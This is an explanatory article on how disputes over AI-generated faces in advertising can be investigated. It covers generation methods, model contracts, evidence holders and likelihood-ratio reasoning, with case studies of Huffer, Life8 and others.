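# Tracing the origin of AI-generated faces in advertising: how a brand's account can be proved or disproved

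## What an origin dispute asks and how advertising faces are made

Advertisers now use synthetic faces, which are faces in images made wholly or partly by generative AI. Some depict no real person, while others are digital replicas, AI-made depictions of an identifiable person. Viewers often cannot tell which kind an ad shows. Brands have a financial reason to use both. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) put the saving on pictures for retail websites at 90% or more, compared with a shoot with human models.

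A dispute over origin starts when someone recognises their own face in an advertisement and the brand says that the face came from somewhere else. Origin here means how, when and by whom an image was made, with what tool and from what inputs. For example, a woman tells a clothing company that she is the person in its advertisement, and the company replies that an AI tool made the picture and that no real person appears in it. Both may be sincere, and both may even be partly right, since a tool can make a new picture from an old photograph of her.

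### Five questions in one

The exchange mixes together five questions of fact:

- Did an AI system generate the image? The answer concerns how the pixels arose and leaves open whether they depict a real person.
- Did someone edit a photograph? A model may have stood in front of the camera and still look different in the advertisement.
- Which tool did the work? Tools leave different marks and their providers keep different logs, so the answer decides where to look next.
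- Whose pictures went in? This is usually what the complainant most wants to know, and the finished image is often a poor guide to it.
- Who ordered the image? It may have been the brand, an agency, a freelancer, or a stranger trading on the brand's name.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. The clothing company's reply, "AI made it", is about generation. It could be true even if a staff member had first uploaded the woman's portrait, so it doesn't establish what the inputs were.

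Likeness and permission are easy to confuse with origin. Likeness means the features by which others recognise a person, which may include a tattoo, a hairstyle or a way of standing as well as the face. A picture can match someone's likeness by coincidence. Permission is also separate from origin. If a brand used a woman's photograph under a contract that allows it, she is right to say the picture came from her photograph but may still lose the dispute.

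### Six ways to make an advertising face

Many image generators work by removing noise, or random speckle. During training, a program adds speckle to millions of captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the speckle so that the network can subtract it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure speckle and subtracts a little at a time, while the words of a prompt steer each step towards pictures with similar captions. Other generators build the picture piece by piece, roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence. In many noise-removing tools, a number called the seed fixes the starting speckle. Someone who has kept the seed, the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the tool can often recreate the same face, or nearly the same one.

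The simplest method is to use a text prompt alone. The user describes a person, generates a batch of candidates and picks one. Marketing-Interactive's *AI is reshaping beauty, but can fashion keep its soul?* describes a two-page Guess advertisement in the August 2025 issue of US *Vogue* that featured a model who does not exist. In such a case, it is easy to establish that the face was generated, especially when the brand admits it, but hard to establish what inputs shaped it, because the generator learned from pictures of real people. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *How AI, Digital Doubles, and New Laws Are Rewriting Fashion and Beauty* lists fashion photography, runway imagery, influencer content, scraped social media and e-commerce catalogues among the training material. A woman whose portraits were in that material slightly influenced every face the tool produces, but usually nobody can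 trace a particular face back to her. If a face resembles her, the resemblance may be chance, but a user can also type a well-known person's name into the prompt, and generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost whole.

A user can also give the tool a source image, an existing picture to work from. In one common technique, the tool partially obscures the source image with noise, then removes the noise, guided by a prompt. A little noise preserves the pose, the light and most of the face, while a lot preserves only the rough composition. Other tools turn the source image into a list of numbers that guides the whole generation, so they can keep a face while changing everything around it. The inputs are hard to prove here too, but for a different reason. The output may contain no pixels copied from the source image, so the proof lies outside the file, in an upload log or a folder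 on someone's computer.

Sometimes the source is recognisable anyway. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), a blog post that relays a *Guardian* report, describes an advertisement made from a selfie that the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman had taken in her car years earlier. In the advertisement, she appeared to hold up a vial of weight-loss medication for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of. Recognising a particular photograph, with its background and camera angle, is much stronger evidence about inputs than recognising a face, but it does not explain the order.

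To repaint part of a photograph, which software makers call inpainting, the user marks an area (the mask), such as the eyes or a sleeve, and the generator fills it with new content that fits the surroundings. Everything outside the mask stays more or less as the camera recorded it. The useful question is therefore which areas are new, because no single answer covers the whole picture. Investigators may also struggle to tell which tool was used, since a retoucher can make many of the same changes by hand. Michelle (2026), in *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes*, reports a dispute of this type, in which the model Elii Emeghebo says that the menswear retailer Peter Jackson used AI to alter his appearance in a campaign. The dispute is about what happened to the photograph after it was taken, since there is no doubt that he posed for it.

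A face swap needs pictures of two people. The software finds the face in the target picture, which supplies the body, locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and aligns the two faces. A network then reduces the other person's face to a set of numbers that represent identity, draws a face with that identity in the target's pose, expression and lighting, and blends the edges. The question of whose pictures were used therefore has two correct answers. The person who supplied the body may recognise her hands or posture under a stranger's face, and a brand does not resolve her claim by truthfully naming the owner of the face.

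A more elaborate method is to tune a model on one person by continuing an existing generator's training on a small set of photographs of that person, often labelled with an unusual word. Prompts containing that word then produce the same person in clothes she has never worn and places she has never been. Body scans can serve a similar purpose. H&M announced replicas of real models in March 2025, and one promotional image shows the model Yar Aguer beside her digital twin. Mateescu, West and Pinto (2025), in *Fashion's Data Doubles*, found it unclear which of the two was the real Aguer. In Argentina, the start-up Delfi, which produces fashion campaigns with AI, now offers virtual clones of celebrities, according to Slotnisky (2026) in *Cómo Maxi López, Hernán Drago y Javier Calamaro se transformaron en modelos*.

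Tuning makes both the inputs and the orders hard to establish. The model was tuned on the photographs months or years before it generated the disputed image, perhaps at another company, and whoever typed the final prompt may never have seen them. If the training set included several people, the generated face can partly resemble each of them without exactly matching any.

Manual compositing is the oldest method. A composite is a single image assembled from parts of several others, which may be photographs, generated material or both. An artist cuts out the parts in an editing program, stacks them in layers, matches colour and grain, and exports a flat picture. One model whom Mateescu and colleagues interviewed called the practice "Frankensteining". Composites make it easy to misjudge whether an image was generated, because a badly matched neck or an impossible shadow looks like an AI error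 to many viewers even when no generator was involved. A composite also has several inputs, which the layered working file would show separately, but only the flat export goes to the publisher.

Real campaigns mix these methods. A studio can generate a figure from text, swap in a face, repaint the hands and finish the picture manually. The statement "we used AI" is true of almost any such mix, so it gives little information about how the picture was made.

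### What brands now ask of models

The contract behind a shoot can show which of these methods a brand had in mind. *Fashion's AI era* (Nagaland Post, 2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation of October 2026, is based on interviews with 15 model agency directors and more than a dozen confidential, unsigned photo-shoot contracts. *Marcas de moda piden en borradores de contratos usar imágenes de modelos* (Salaverri, 2026) gives the clauses brand by brand.

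In a casting sheet, Diesel asked participants to accept that their facial features and body proportions could be altered or reconstructed, that faces could be swapped between models, and that one participant's face could be placed on another person's body. Calvin Klein asked a model to let it train AI tools, without extra pay, on "reasonably unrecognisable" images of her that left out her face, scars and tattoos. An advertisement that later drew on those images might not resemble her in any way she could point to. Reale Actives, a skincare brand that the content creator Alix Earle founded in 2026, sought the right to make AI replicas of models and use them for a year without further payment. L'Oréal made a narrower request, to use AI to retouch and adapt products, packaging and shades.

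OTB, which owns Diesel, said the sheet was for a single campaign and does not reflect its usual contracts. Calvin Klein said it is testing and learning in a fast-changing field and follows the rules. L'Oréal did not comment on the clause but said it uses customary post-production tools that do not alter models' images. Reale Actives said it had not replicated any model and that the wording came from a production partner. If so, a brand can send out terms for making replicas that another company wrote. That possibility is relevant when a brand says it does not know how an image was made.

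Such a draft is good evidence that a brand, or someone working for it, had thought about a particular use. It is weak evidence that the use took place, since nobody had signed the documents that Reuters saw. A narrow list of permitted uses does not rule much out either, because the drafts contained phrases such as "including" and "without limitation", which lawyers use to obtain permissions that the text does not list. Melanie Howard of the law firm Loeb & Loeb, who represents both brands and models, told Reuters that the ambiguity is dangerous and makes it very hard for a model to object to an unauthorised use.

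A model may also not know what she agreed to. Mateescu and colleagues interviewed 21 models and found that many never see their contracts with client companies, because the agency reviews and signs them on the models' behalf. A model can therefore say in good faith that she never consented even though a signed consent exists. Some brands also use AI tools when their contracts don't mention AI, so a brand can have a model's photographs and a suitable tool but no agreement that covers the use.

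### Who holds the evidence

The finished advertisement is public, but most of what would explain how it was made is not. Process records (the prompts, input files, logs, drafts and invoices left over from making an image) are spread among six parties.

| Holder | What it is likely to have | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Original camera files, the frames before and after the chosen one, delivery emails | Editing, inputs |
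| Model agency | Bookings, contracts, releases, portfolio pictures and a list of who received them | Inputs, permission |
| Brand | Brief, approvals, invoices, correspondence with suppliers | Who ordered it |
| Creative agency or production company | Prompts, source images, masks, layered files, rejected drafts | All five |
| Tool provider | Account logs, uploads, times of generation, sometimes a detector for its own marks | Generation, tool, inputs |
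| Advertising platform | The file as the advertiser uploaded it, the advertiser's account, payment details, dates | Who ordered it |

For her part, the complainant has her own dated pictures and a record of where she posted them. If a photograph first appeared after the advertisement did, it cannot have been the source.

The creative agency has the best records, but it often has no direct relationship with the complainant and may have promised its client confidentiality. The brand answers her letter but may know only what its supplier reported. Tool providers delete logs on their own schedules, so delay destroys evidence. Model agencies are in an awkward position because they deal with both sides. According to Foley & Lardner (2026), a New York law that took effect in 2025 prohibits model management companies from creating or altering a model's digital replica without her clear written consent.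 A New York agency that helped make a replica should therefore be able to produce that consent, and one that cannot would need to explain why. When the complainant doesn't know the advertiser, the platform may be the only identifiable party that knows who paid. Schuman and her manager reported the Gala advertisement to Meta, and according to SmarterArticles it took weeks of badgering to get it removed.

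### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Few of these records settle a dispute alone. The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly a record supports one account over its rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio above 1 supports the first account, a ratio below 1 supports the second, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

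Take a detector, which is software that estimates from the pixels whether an image is generated or altered. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 90% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of photographs. The 5% is its false positive rate, the frequency with which a test gives a yes when the true answer is no. For a flag, the likelihood ratio is

0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

The probability that an image is generated depends as much on the odds before the test as on the ratio, so a ratio of 18 does not by itself make it nearly certain. Suppose that 10% of advertising images of this type are generated. The odds before the test are then 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

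Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such images, 100 are generated, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 900 are photographs, and it flags 45. A third of the 135 flags are therefore wrong, although the detector errs on only one photograph in twenty. If half of the images were generated, a flagged image would have about a 95% chance of being generated. If only 1% were, the chance would be about 15%. Actual error rates differ between detectors and between kinds of image, so interpreting a flag requires reliable figures for the detector and the kind of image in question.

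A flag from this sort of detector is also evidence only about whether the image was AI-generated. The detector reacts to traces of generation, which are about as likely when the user uploaded the complainant's portrait as when the user typed a sentence. The likelihood ratio for whether the user uploaded that portrait is therefore close to 1. Running a second detector does not change that ratio, and it may add little evidence even about generation. The two detectors' ratios can be multiplied only if their errors are independent, and detectors trained on similar images tend to fail on the same ones.

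The ratio also shows how much weight to give a common company statement, "we have found no evidence that her photograph was used". Finding nothing counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found something if the claim were true. Suppose that 30% of generated advertisements still carry an identifying mark when they reach the public and that photographs never carry one. The absence of a mark then has a ratio of 0.70 to 1, which lowers a 10% chance that an image was generated only to about 7%. Now suppose that an examiner searches the complete upload logs of the account that made the image, and that these would show the complainant's photograph 98 times in 100 if someone had used it. An empty result then has a ratio of 0.02, which lowers a 50% chance that the photograph was used to about 2%. A company could describe either result as "no evidence", but only the log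 search comes close to being evidence that nobody used the photograph. If nobody searched, the statement carries no weight.

A brand's case is stronger still if it can document a different origin for the face. It could produce the original camera files from a shoot with another model, or a prompt and seed that regenerate the face without a source image. A denial alone is much weaker evidence, because a company that did use the photograph would also have reason to deny it. In the 2026 dispute over the fashion label Huffer, it took a private investigation to test the denial.

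## Huffer, 2026: a denial tested by a private investigation

Huffer is a New Zealand streetwear label. In 2026 Elijah Timmins-Scanlon, an Auckland model who had worked for it, saw a Huffer advertisement on Instagram showing a man who looked like him. He thought the man might be his brother, who had recently modelled for the brand. When he zoomed in, he decided it was neither of them. In *The Dynasty's Dupe*, his account for a New Zealand fashion website, he describes the figure as a mix of himself and his brother.

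He waited some weeks before going public. Other models told him they were unhappy that Huffer was making AI versions of them, and he went through the brand's Instagram page trying to separate real models from generated ones. He found this easy because New Zealand has few models and they tend to know each other. A face that nobody in the industry recognises is therefore fair evidence that the model was generated, although a brand can also hire from abroad. Under one picture he commented that the AI model "actually goes hard", meaning it was impressive. Huffer deleted the comment and blocked him, and he says it also blocked two booking agents at his agency, Red11. He then posted a video accusing the brand of generating models from the likenesses of people in its earlier campaigns.

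### How the brand's answers changed

*'I saw an ad that looked like me'* (Crutchley, 2026) reported the first answers of Kate Berry, Huffer's managing director, on 4 June. Berry said nobody had changed the faces of Huffer's models beyond normal computer-assisted design, and nobody was taking models the company had paid "and changing them". Asked whether the man in the picture was a real human, she replied: "I am not commenting on specific images." In 1News' *Huffer accused of using AI to recreate real models without permission*, she repeatedly declined to say directly whether real models' images had been used to make AI content.

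Berry told the broadcaster RNZ that any likeness was a "coincidence", according to The Spinoff's *Huffer, the AI accusation and the question that remains* (2026), but she still refused to say whether AI had made the image. Only someone who knows what went into an image can confidently call a likeness a coincidence, and Berry did so before the company had commissioned any inquiry.

By the middle of June Huffer had admitted that the advertisement was AI-generated. Te Ao Māori News' *Who owns your face in the age of A.I?* reports the admission and a firmer denial from Berry, who said that Huffer "categorically" did not generate images from New Zealand models it had paid. She also said that the technology to generate an image from an individual person did not exist. She was wrong about that, because face swaps, source images and tuned AI models all produce new pictures from photographs of one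 person, and all were in common use by then. Four models had meanwhile given Te Ao Māori News photographs that they thought strongly resembled Huffer's advertisements.

Huffer also sent Timmins-Scanlon a legal letter asking him to remove or amend any posts that might breach the Harmful Digital Communications Act, New Zealand's law on online abuse. It later apologised for its handling of the affair, took the images down and hired Incident Response Solutions, an Auckland forensic technology and cyber security consultancy, to "establish the facts".

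### What the investigators found

Huffer announced the result at the start of July through a public relations firm, without releasing the report or naming the investigators. According to 1News' *Huffer says probe found 'no evidence' of AI model recreation claims* (2026), the investigation had found "no evidence" that Huffer or its agency used photographs of Timmins-Scanlon or any other model "as prompts, inputs or reference material" for the AI images. Huffer promised a full report for the following Tuesday.

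What it released that week was a summary, which 1News' *Models reject Huffer probe finding their likeness wasn't used in AI ads* describes in detail. It contained these findings:

- The AI process used images from earlier Huffer shoots, after someone had removed the models' faces.
- No New Zealand model was an input for the faces in the disputed images.
- There was no evidence that the images copied, replicated or incorporated any model's facial features.
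- The process does not copy or recreate an identifiable person's face from a source photograph.
- "Clothing, poses and other non-facial attributes" from the original photographs could influence the final image.

The use of shoot photographs is hard to reconcile with the announcement a few days earlier, which implied that no photographs of models were used. The two are consistent only if a photograph of a model no longer counts as one after the face is cut out.

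Berry's earlier statement that nobody changed the models' faces may be literally true, if the agency removed the faces and generated others. Her statement that nobody was taking paid models and changing them is much harder to defend, because the process started from pictures of working models and gave the figures new faces. "Coincidence" could still explain the faces, but not the clothes and poses. The model Akshay Raju had already compared a Huffer campaign photograph of himself with one of the advertisements. He said that the clothing, pose and composition looked virtually identical although the face was different, which is what the process described in the summary would produce.

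The admission that shoot photographs were used is more credible than the rest of the summary, because the company that paid for the inquiry would have had no reason to publish an embarrassing claim unless it was true. The findings about faces favour the company, so how far they can be trusted depends on how thoroughly the investigators searched.

The reported findings also leave gaps. "New Zealand models" does not cover models from elsewhere, and the findings do not identify the source of the new faces, which could have been a text prompt, a stock photograph or a library of synthetic faces. A documented source would have been stronger evidence than a failure to find the models' faces. The description of the process is weaker evidence still, because it shows only how the work was supposed to go. An examiner would need records for each image to show that the agency always worked that way.

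It is also unclear how much of each photograph remains in the advertisement. If the agency repainted only the missing head, the body is the photographed model's, almost pixel for pixel. If the tool used the photograph only as a guide, it redrew the body in a similar pose. Someone with the frames from the shoot could test this without Huffer's help by laying the advertisement over them. Fabric doesn't crease the same way twice, so folds that line up throughout a jacket would identify the source frame.

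Cutting a face out of a picture does not always remove all the information about what the person looks like. A generator fills the hole to match the surroundings, and the hairline, ears, neck and skin tone limit what kind of face will fit. The new face may therefore be of the same general type as the old one, even though the tool never received the old one. The strength of this effect would depend on where the agency made the cut.

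### Whether a likeness stops at the face

Huffer's defence relies on copyright and on taking "likeness" to mean the face. It said it could use the pictures because it owned the copyright in the original product photography. This is plausible, since New Zealand's Copyright Act gives the copyright in a commissioned photograph to whoever commissioned and paid for it, unless the parties agree otherwise. But the claim may not cover every picture. Timmins-Scanlon reports that a photographer who shot a Huffer campaign told him he had not given permission for AI versions of his work. The photographer's account is second-hand, and a campaign shoot may have had different terms from product photography.

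Copyright is also only one of the permissions involved. Management Magazine's *Avoiding the AI minefield* points out that it protects photographs but not anyone's face or voice. The right to use a model's appearance normally comes from the booking agreement.

Timmins-Scanlon called the findings "cherry-picked truths" and said that Huffer had not denied taking the models' bodies and changing the faces. Raju argued that the photographs were the work of both the model and the photographer, and that both should be asked for permission and paid when they are reused. Caitlin Hadlee, a lawyer at Hudson Gavin Martin who specialises in entertainment and intellectual property disputes, told 1News that the findings settle only whether Huffer or its agency used the models' faces as prompts or inputs. She said that for people whose job is to model clothes, the body is arguably a key element of their likeness.

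Hadlee's argument is consistent with how clothing brands hire models, for their bodies as well as their faces. But a likeness has to be something by which others can recognise a person, such as a distinctive build, a tattoo or an unusual haircut. Much of what Raju pointed to was detail like a jacket or a common standing pose, which identifies the photograph but not the man in it. His comparison is strong evidence that the agency used a particular picture, but weaker evidence that the public would recognise him in the result. The models may therefore have a better complaint about the use of their photographs than about their likeness.

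That complaint depends on the terms of the booking agreements. Mandy Jacobsen, who owns Red11, said AI was never part of the agreed use. She told Crutchley that the agency's invoices forbid clients to manipulate an image without the agency's permission. Replacing a person's head with a generated one is manipulation in any ordinary sense, but an invoice usually arrives after the job, so a client could argue that the term came too late to bind it. Raju believed that his agency contract required disclosure of any AI use.

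Other New Zealand agencies already had clearer terms. *Why the debate around AI-generated models matters* (Murray, 2026) quotes Andi Plowright of 62 Management, whose booking conditions now name AI as a use that the client must negotiate and the model must approve. Katherine Lowe of the agency Super told The Spinoff that she rewrote all the agency's terms after H&M announced its digital replicas in 2025. *Fashion Quarterly*, which Murray edits, paid a real model for her likeness when it tried an AI shoot in 2023.

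Contracts matter so much here because New Zealand has no separate right to control the commercial use of one's likeness. A model can argue under the Fair Trading Act that an advertisement misleads the public into thinking he endorses the brand. Duncan Cotterill's *Your face, their data* adds passing off, a court claim against someone who falsely suggests a commercial connection, and notes that both claims are most relevant to people whose image has commercial value. According to HGM Legal's *Deepfakes and style mimicking*, a person who is not famous enough for either claim may have no remedy. The *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), which is still pending, would extend the law on intimate recordings to synthetic ones and would not help a clothing model. For someone who is not well known, proof of which photographs were put into the AI system may therefore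 be more useful than proof of a resemblance, because a breach of contract does not depend on fame.

After the inquiry, Huffer published an AI policy. 1News reported that in it the company promised to obtain "explicit written consent" before making AI pictures from anyone's photograph or likeness, and to keep within the original usage agreement when reusing a model's earlier photographs. Because the consent promise covers photographs as well as likenesses, on a plain reading it would apply to the process the investigators described, even with the face removed, though the policy is not an admission about the past.

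### What an inquiry paid for by one party is worth

Huffer said it considered the matter "independently and comprehensively investigated" and warned it would protect its reputation if the allegations continued. It sent another legal letter to Timmins-Scanlon, and Jacobsen has asked the company to withdraw its letters to both of them.

When a company commissions an inquiry into its own conduct, it normally chooses the investigators, frames their questions, supplies much of the material and decides what to publish. Honest investigators can still produce a misleading result, because they answer the question they were asked using the files they received. In its profile on Canopy, Incident Response Solutions offers work to a "Forensic standard" and says, "We strive to make you look good, even in times of crisis." CyberGuide's *Incident Response Solutions Limited* lists crisis management among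 the firm's specialities. This is ordinary marketing and no evidence of bias in this case, but it is a reminder that such a firm works for its client.

An outside reader cannot tell how thorough the search was. If the investigators had complete copies of the agency's computers and the AI provider's logs, their clean result is strong evidence that no model's face was used. But if they had only a folder of files that the agency had selected, their chance of finding a face that had been used might have been just 20% (an invented figure). The clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.80 and would lower a 50% chance that the face was used only to about 44%.

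The full report should show which kind of search it was. When 1News asked for it, Huffer said that access would require a non-disclosure agreement, citing legal privilege and commercial sensitivity. These can be real concerns, since a report may reveal a supplier's methods, and privilege protects some documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit. But a journalist who signs may be unable to publish what she learns. Without the report, outsiders have no good reason to assume that the search was thorough, though withholding it isn't evidence that it contains something damaging, because companies with nothing to hide also keep privileged documents private.

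Another reason for caution is that the full report could qualify the summary, just as the summary reversed what the earlier announcement had seemed to mean.

When a client commissions only one investigation, a clean result has the same ratio whether or not the client would have published a bad one. The common objection that clients can bury bad results therefore matters less than it seems. The greater danger is that a client keeps hiring investigators until one gives a clean report. If each investigator has a 50% chance of missing a face that did go in, and their errors are independent, a client who can hire up to three in turn has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report. This raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.875, which makes the published report nearly worthless. Nothing suggests that Huffer did this. A company can rule it out by announcing the investigator and the questions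 before the work begins.

Huffer could still have the findings checked without publishing trade secrets. The two sides could jointly choose an expert to read the report under a confidentiality agreement and publish only an opinion on whether the search was good enough to support the conclusions.

### What a full examination would contain

An examiner who wants to know what went into an image should first make a complete copy of its maker's computers and cloud folders, so that nobody decides in advance which files matter. The examiner then computes a hash of each file, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash can be treated as identical. If a portrait in the agency's upload folder has the same hash as one that Red11 sent to Huffer, the agency had that portrait.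 Hashes also let anyone check later that the evidence has not changed since it was copied.

Hashes are poor at proving absence, because cropping or resaving a photograph, or cutting out a face, changes its hash. Huffer's faceless pictures would match nothing in a photographer's archive, so the examiner would have to pair them by eye or with software that compares how pictures look. This requires the original camera files, including the frames that nobody chose. Originals also matter for authenticity. According to Ave Maria School of Law, the expert for Johnny Depp's side in the 2022 Depp v. Heard defamation trial testified that Amber Heard's photographs could not be validated because they were not originals.

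The most important evidence in the Huffer case would be the faceless pictures exactly as the AI tool received them. "Removed" can mean that the agency painted over the face or cropped it out before uploading the picture, or that it marked the face inside the tool as an area to repaint. In the second case, the tool receives the whole photograph together with the mask, and some tools let the user start the repainting from whatever lies under the mask, so the original face can still shape the new one. A face that was made transparent may also survive in the file, because a PNG can retain the colours of pixels that display as transparent. In the 1News account, the face was removed beforehand, which suggests painting over or cropping, but only the files could confirm this.

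Prompts are good evidence of what the user wanted. One that names a human model, or asks for the same man with a slightly different face, is close to an admission. If the user also uploaded a photograph, a prompt that names nobody proves little, because the photograph already supplies the description. The source of the prompt also matters, because anyone can type a harmless one into a document afterwards, whereas some tools that run on the user's own computer automatically save the prompt, seed and settings in the image file.

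The examiner also needs the exact version of the generating model, both to repeat the work and to check whether the model was tuned on a person's portraits. A model tuned this way can produce that person's face with no photograph among the inputs. A finding that no face was an input therefore rules out this method only if the investigators also looked for tuned models and the pictures used to tune them.

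An AI provider's account logs can show who uploaded what, and when. They are particularly strong evidence because the provider holds them and the customer usually cannot alter them. But they cover only disclosed accounts, and a freelancer may have used a personal subscription. Heather Barnhart of Cellebrite, a company that sells digital investigation tools, recommends tracing payments, since people who make sophisticated images usually have to pay for the tool. An examiner can check card statements and expense claims against the disclosed accounts.

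Layered working files can show how the picture was made, and a layer beneath a generated head may still hold the whole original photograph. Early drafts may resemble the source more closely than the finished picture does. Deleted drafts often survive in backups, version histories and email attachments, though a modern solid-state drive may permanently erase its copies soon after deletion. The date of a deletion can also be evidence. Agencies routinely delete old projects, but one that deleted only a single campaign's drafts in the week after Timmins-Scanlon's video would need to explain why.

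An agency could mislead without forging anything, by handing over every attempt that used a faceless photograph and leaving out the few that used a portrait. The best protection is a count from another source. If the provider billed for 400 generations and the agency's folder holds 250, the examiner should ask for the missing 150 before reporting that there is no evidence. Outside a lawsuit such as Pujols v. Rainbow, which an American model brought against a retailer, a complainant has few ways to demand these records.

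### Making the image again

The most direct way to test a brand's account is to follow it and see whether it produces the same picture. The examiner loads the same version of the model, enters the same prompt, inputs, settings and seed, and compares the result with the advertisement. Two independent runs would not agree by chance on every fold, hair and shadow, so a match shows that the items the brand listed are enough to make the picture. This rules out an undisclosed portrait in that step.

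An earlier step may still have used a human model's portrait. Someone can generate a face from the portrait in March, save it as a synthetic face, and use it as an input in May. Rerunning the May step will succeed, but the portrait won't appear anywhere in it. The examiner therefore has to trace each input back to a camera file or a text prompt. Retouching after generation also needs a separate explanation, which the layered files may provide.

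A failed rerun is much weaker evidence, especially when the model runs on a provider's servers. The provider may have updated or withdrawn that version. Many services do not reveal the seed, and some rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. Even with identical settings, small rounding differences can arise from how a server groups requests, and they can build up over the many steps of generating an image. An honest agency could fail the test for any of these reasons. Failure is stronger evidence when the agency ran the model on its own machine and kept everything needed for the rerun, although a different graphics card or software library can still alter details.

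When an exact rerun is impossible, the examiner can measure how often the disputed resemblance arises. The examiner generates one set of images from the faceless photographs alone, as in Huffer's account, and another with Timmins-Scanlon's portrait added. Suppose that 2 of 400 images in the first set look like him, against 120 of 400 in the second. A resemblance would then be 60 times as probable if his portrait had been used. This test needs no seed and tolerates small changes to the AI model. If the agency picked the advertisement from a large batch, the examiner has to imitate that choice too, since someone choosing among a hundred faces may pick one that happens to look like a former model. The count also depends on who judges the likeness and by what standard, which was the difficulty in the Life8 dispute of 2026.

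## Life8, 2026: whether resemblance shows that a person's photograph was used

In July 2026 a friend sent the Taiwanese actor and model Lin Guanyi a screenshot from the website of Life8, a clothing brand, and said the model looked like Lin. Lin had never worked for Life8. He assumed it was a chance resemblance until he zoomed in. The man in the picture had a fold in one upper eyelid but not the other, as Lin did before he had surgery. The man also had Lin's tattoo on the right side of his neck and stood in a pose Lin often uses at work. 柯 (2026), in *男模爆遭Life8用AI生成商品照 品牌一句話網氣炸炎上*, adds that the head was at Lin's usual angle and that the site had many such pictures.

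On 17 July Lin posted a video asking Life8 to explain how it had made the images and to remove them all. He said he had long worried that AI would replace models, but had not expected to be replaced by himself. The images had visible flaws, and he feared that clients would think his face had changed.

Life8 replied in the comments within the hour. It apologised, withdrew the images and said that AI had generated them from instructions. It added that they were not aimed at any particular person, and that it had not "deliberately" used any particular person's photographs or data. 三立娛樂星聞's *Life8被抓包AI盜臉男模遭炎上！官方回應破綻百出「第一句就0分」急改口* (2026) reports that Life8 then wrote on Lin's Instagram page that it had sent him a private message about his portrait rights and licensing, and that many readers took this as an admission.

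### What Life8's answers leave open

The first answer doesn't rule out the use of a photograph. A company can use one without doing so deliberately, for instance when a freelancer supplies a picture without saying where it came from. An image "generated from instructions" can also be based on a photograph, because the instructions to an image tool can include one. A user can also ask a chatbot to describe a photograph of Lin in detail and paste the description into an image generator. The generator then receives only words, but the tattoo and the pose still come from his picture.

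Commenters under the video asked what prompt had produced the tattoo. Neither of Life8's public answers included a prompt. If the picture came from text alone, the company could publish the prompt, and anyone with the same tool could check whether it tends to produce men with tattooed necks.

The message about licensing is only weak evidence that Life8 had used his photograph. A brand in a public row may offer to pay for permission it doesn't think it needs, to end the row sooner. Suppose 80% of brands that had used the photograph would make such an offer, and 40% of brands that had not (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then only 2. The two answers also don't strictly contradict each other, because Life8 had said from the start that it would contact Lin, according to 三立新聞網's *未合作竟撞臉官網！男模揪這2處貓膩疑遭AI複製 Life 8火速撤圖致歉* (2026).

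### Melanie Kieback's "AI twin"

Melanie Kieback, a photographer, blogger and model from Berlin, had made a similar complaint in late February 2026. In a TikTok video she compared a fashion brand's advertisement with photographs of herself from 2023, and pointed to the freckles, the eyebrows and a small bump on the nose. TVovermind's *Model Calls Out Fashion Brand For Plagiarizing Her Likeness With AI Photos* also notes similar clothes in both sets of pictures, including a black jacket, a white skirt and a grey T-shirt.

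Some details did not match. Kieback said the face was slightly different. The Daily Dot's *This is insane* lists her eye colour among the identical features in one place and describes it as altered in another. Kieback had a mullet in 2023, but the woman in the advertisement had hair more like Kieback's in 2026. This counts against the 2023 photographs being the only source, since they don't show the newer hair, though Kieback joked that it made the copy more accurate. Whoever made the image may have changed the hair with a prompt, added a recent picture, or not used her photographs at all.

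Anyone who looks for similarities between two faces will find some. It would be fairer to have someone who has not seen the advertisement list Kieback's distinctive features, then have someone else count how many appear in it and how many are missing. The clothes may be better evidence than the face. A matching grey T-shirt is not evidence on its own, but several matching outfits from one shoot would suggest that someone had the photographs. Kieback did not name the brand, so outsiders cannot ask it what pictures it held.

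The rest of an advertisement can sometimes rule out coincidence when the face alone can't. In April 2025 the content creator Arielle Lorre complained about a video advertisement for the skincare brand Skaind. The company replied that its marketing team had taken the material from an AI platform without knowing that it showed a recognised person. But TVovermind reports that the video also imitated the design of Lorre's podcast and included photos of her boyfriend, which a chance resemblance would not explain.

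### How software compares two faces

Software can score how similar two faces are. Like face-swap software, it first finds the face in each picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

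The software then calculates how similar the two lists are. If the lists are a and b, the usual score is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

Finally, the user chooses a threshold and counts any higher score as a match. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly matches, but it also makes the software miss more pairs that show the same person.

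The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs on large collections of official photographs. In March 2026 Biometric Update reported that developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's one-to-one comparison test. An algorithm from the company Iris ID, whose best ranking was 112th, missed 1.08% of the pairs of border photographs that showed the same person, when set to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people. Even a program well below the top of the ranking is therefore very good at comparing ordinary photographs of real people.

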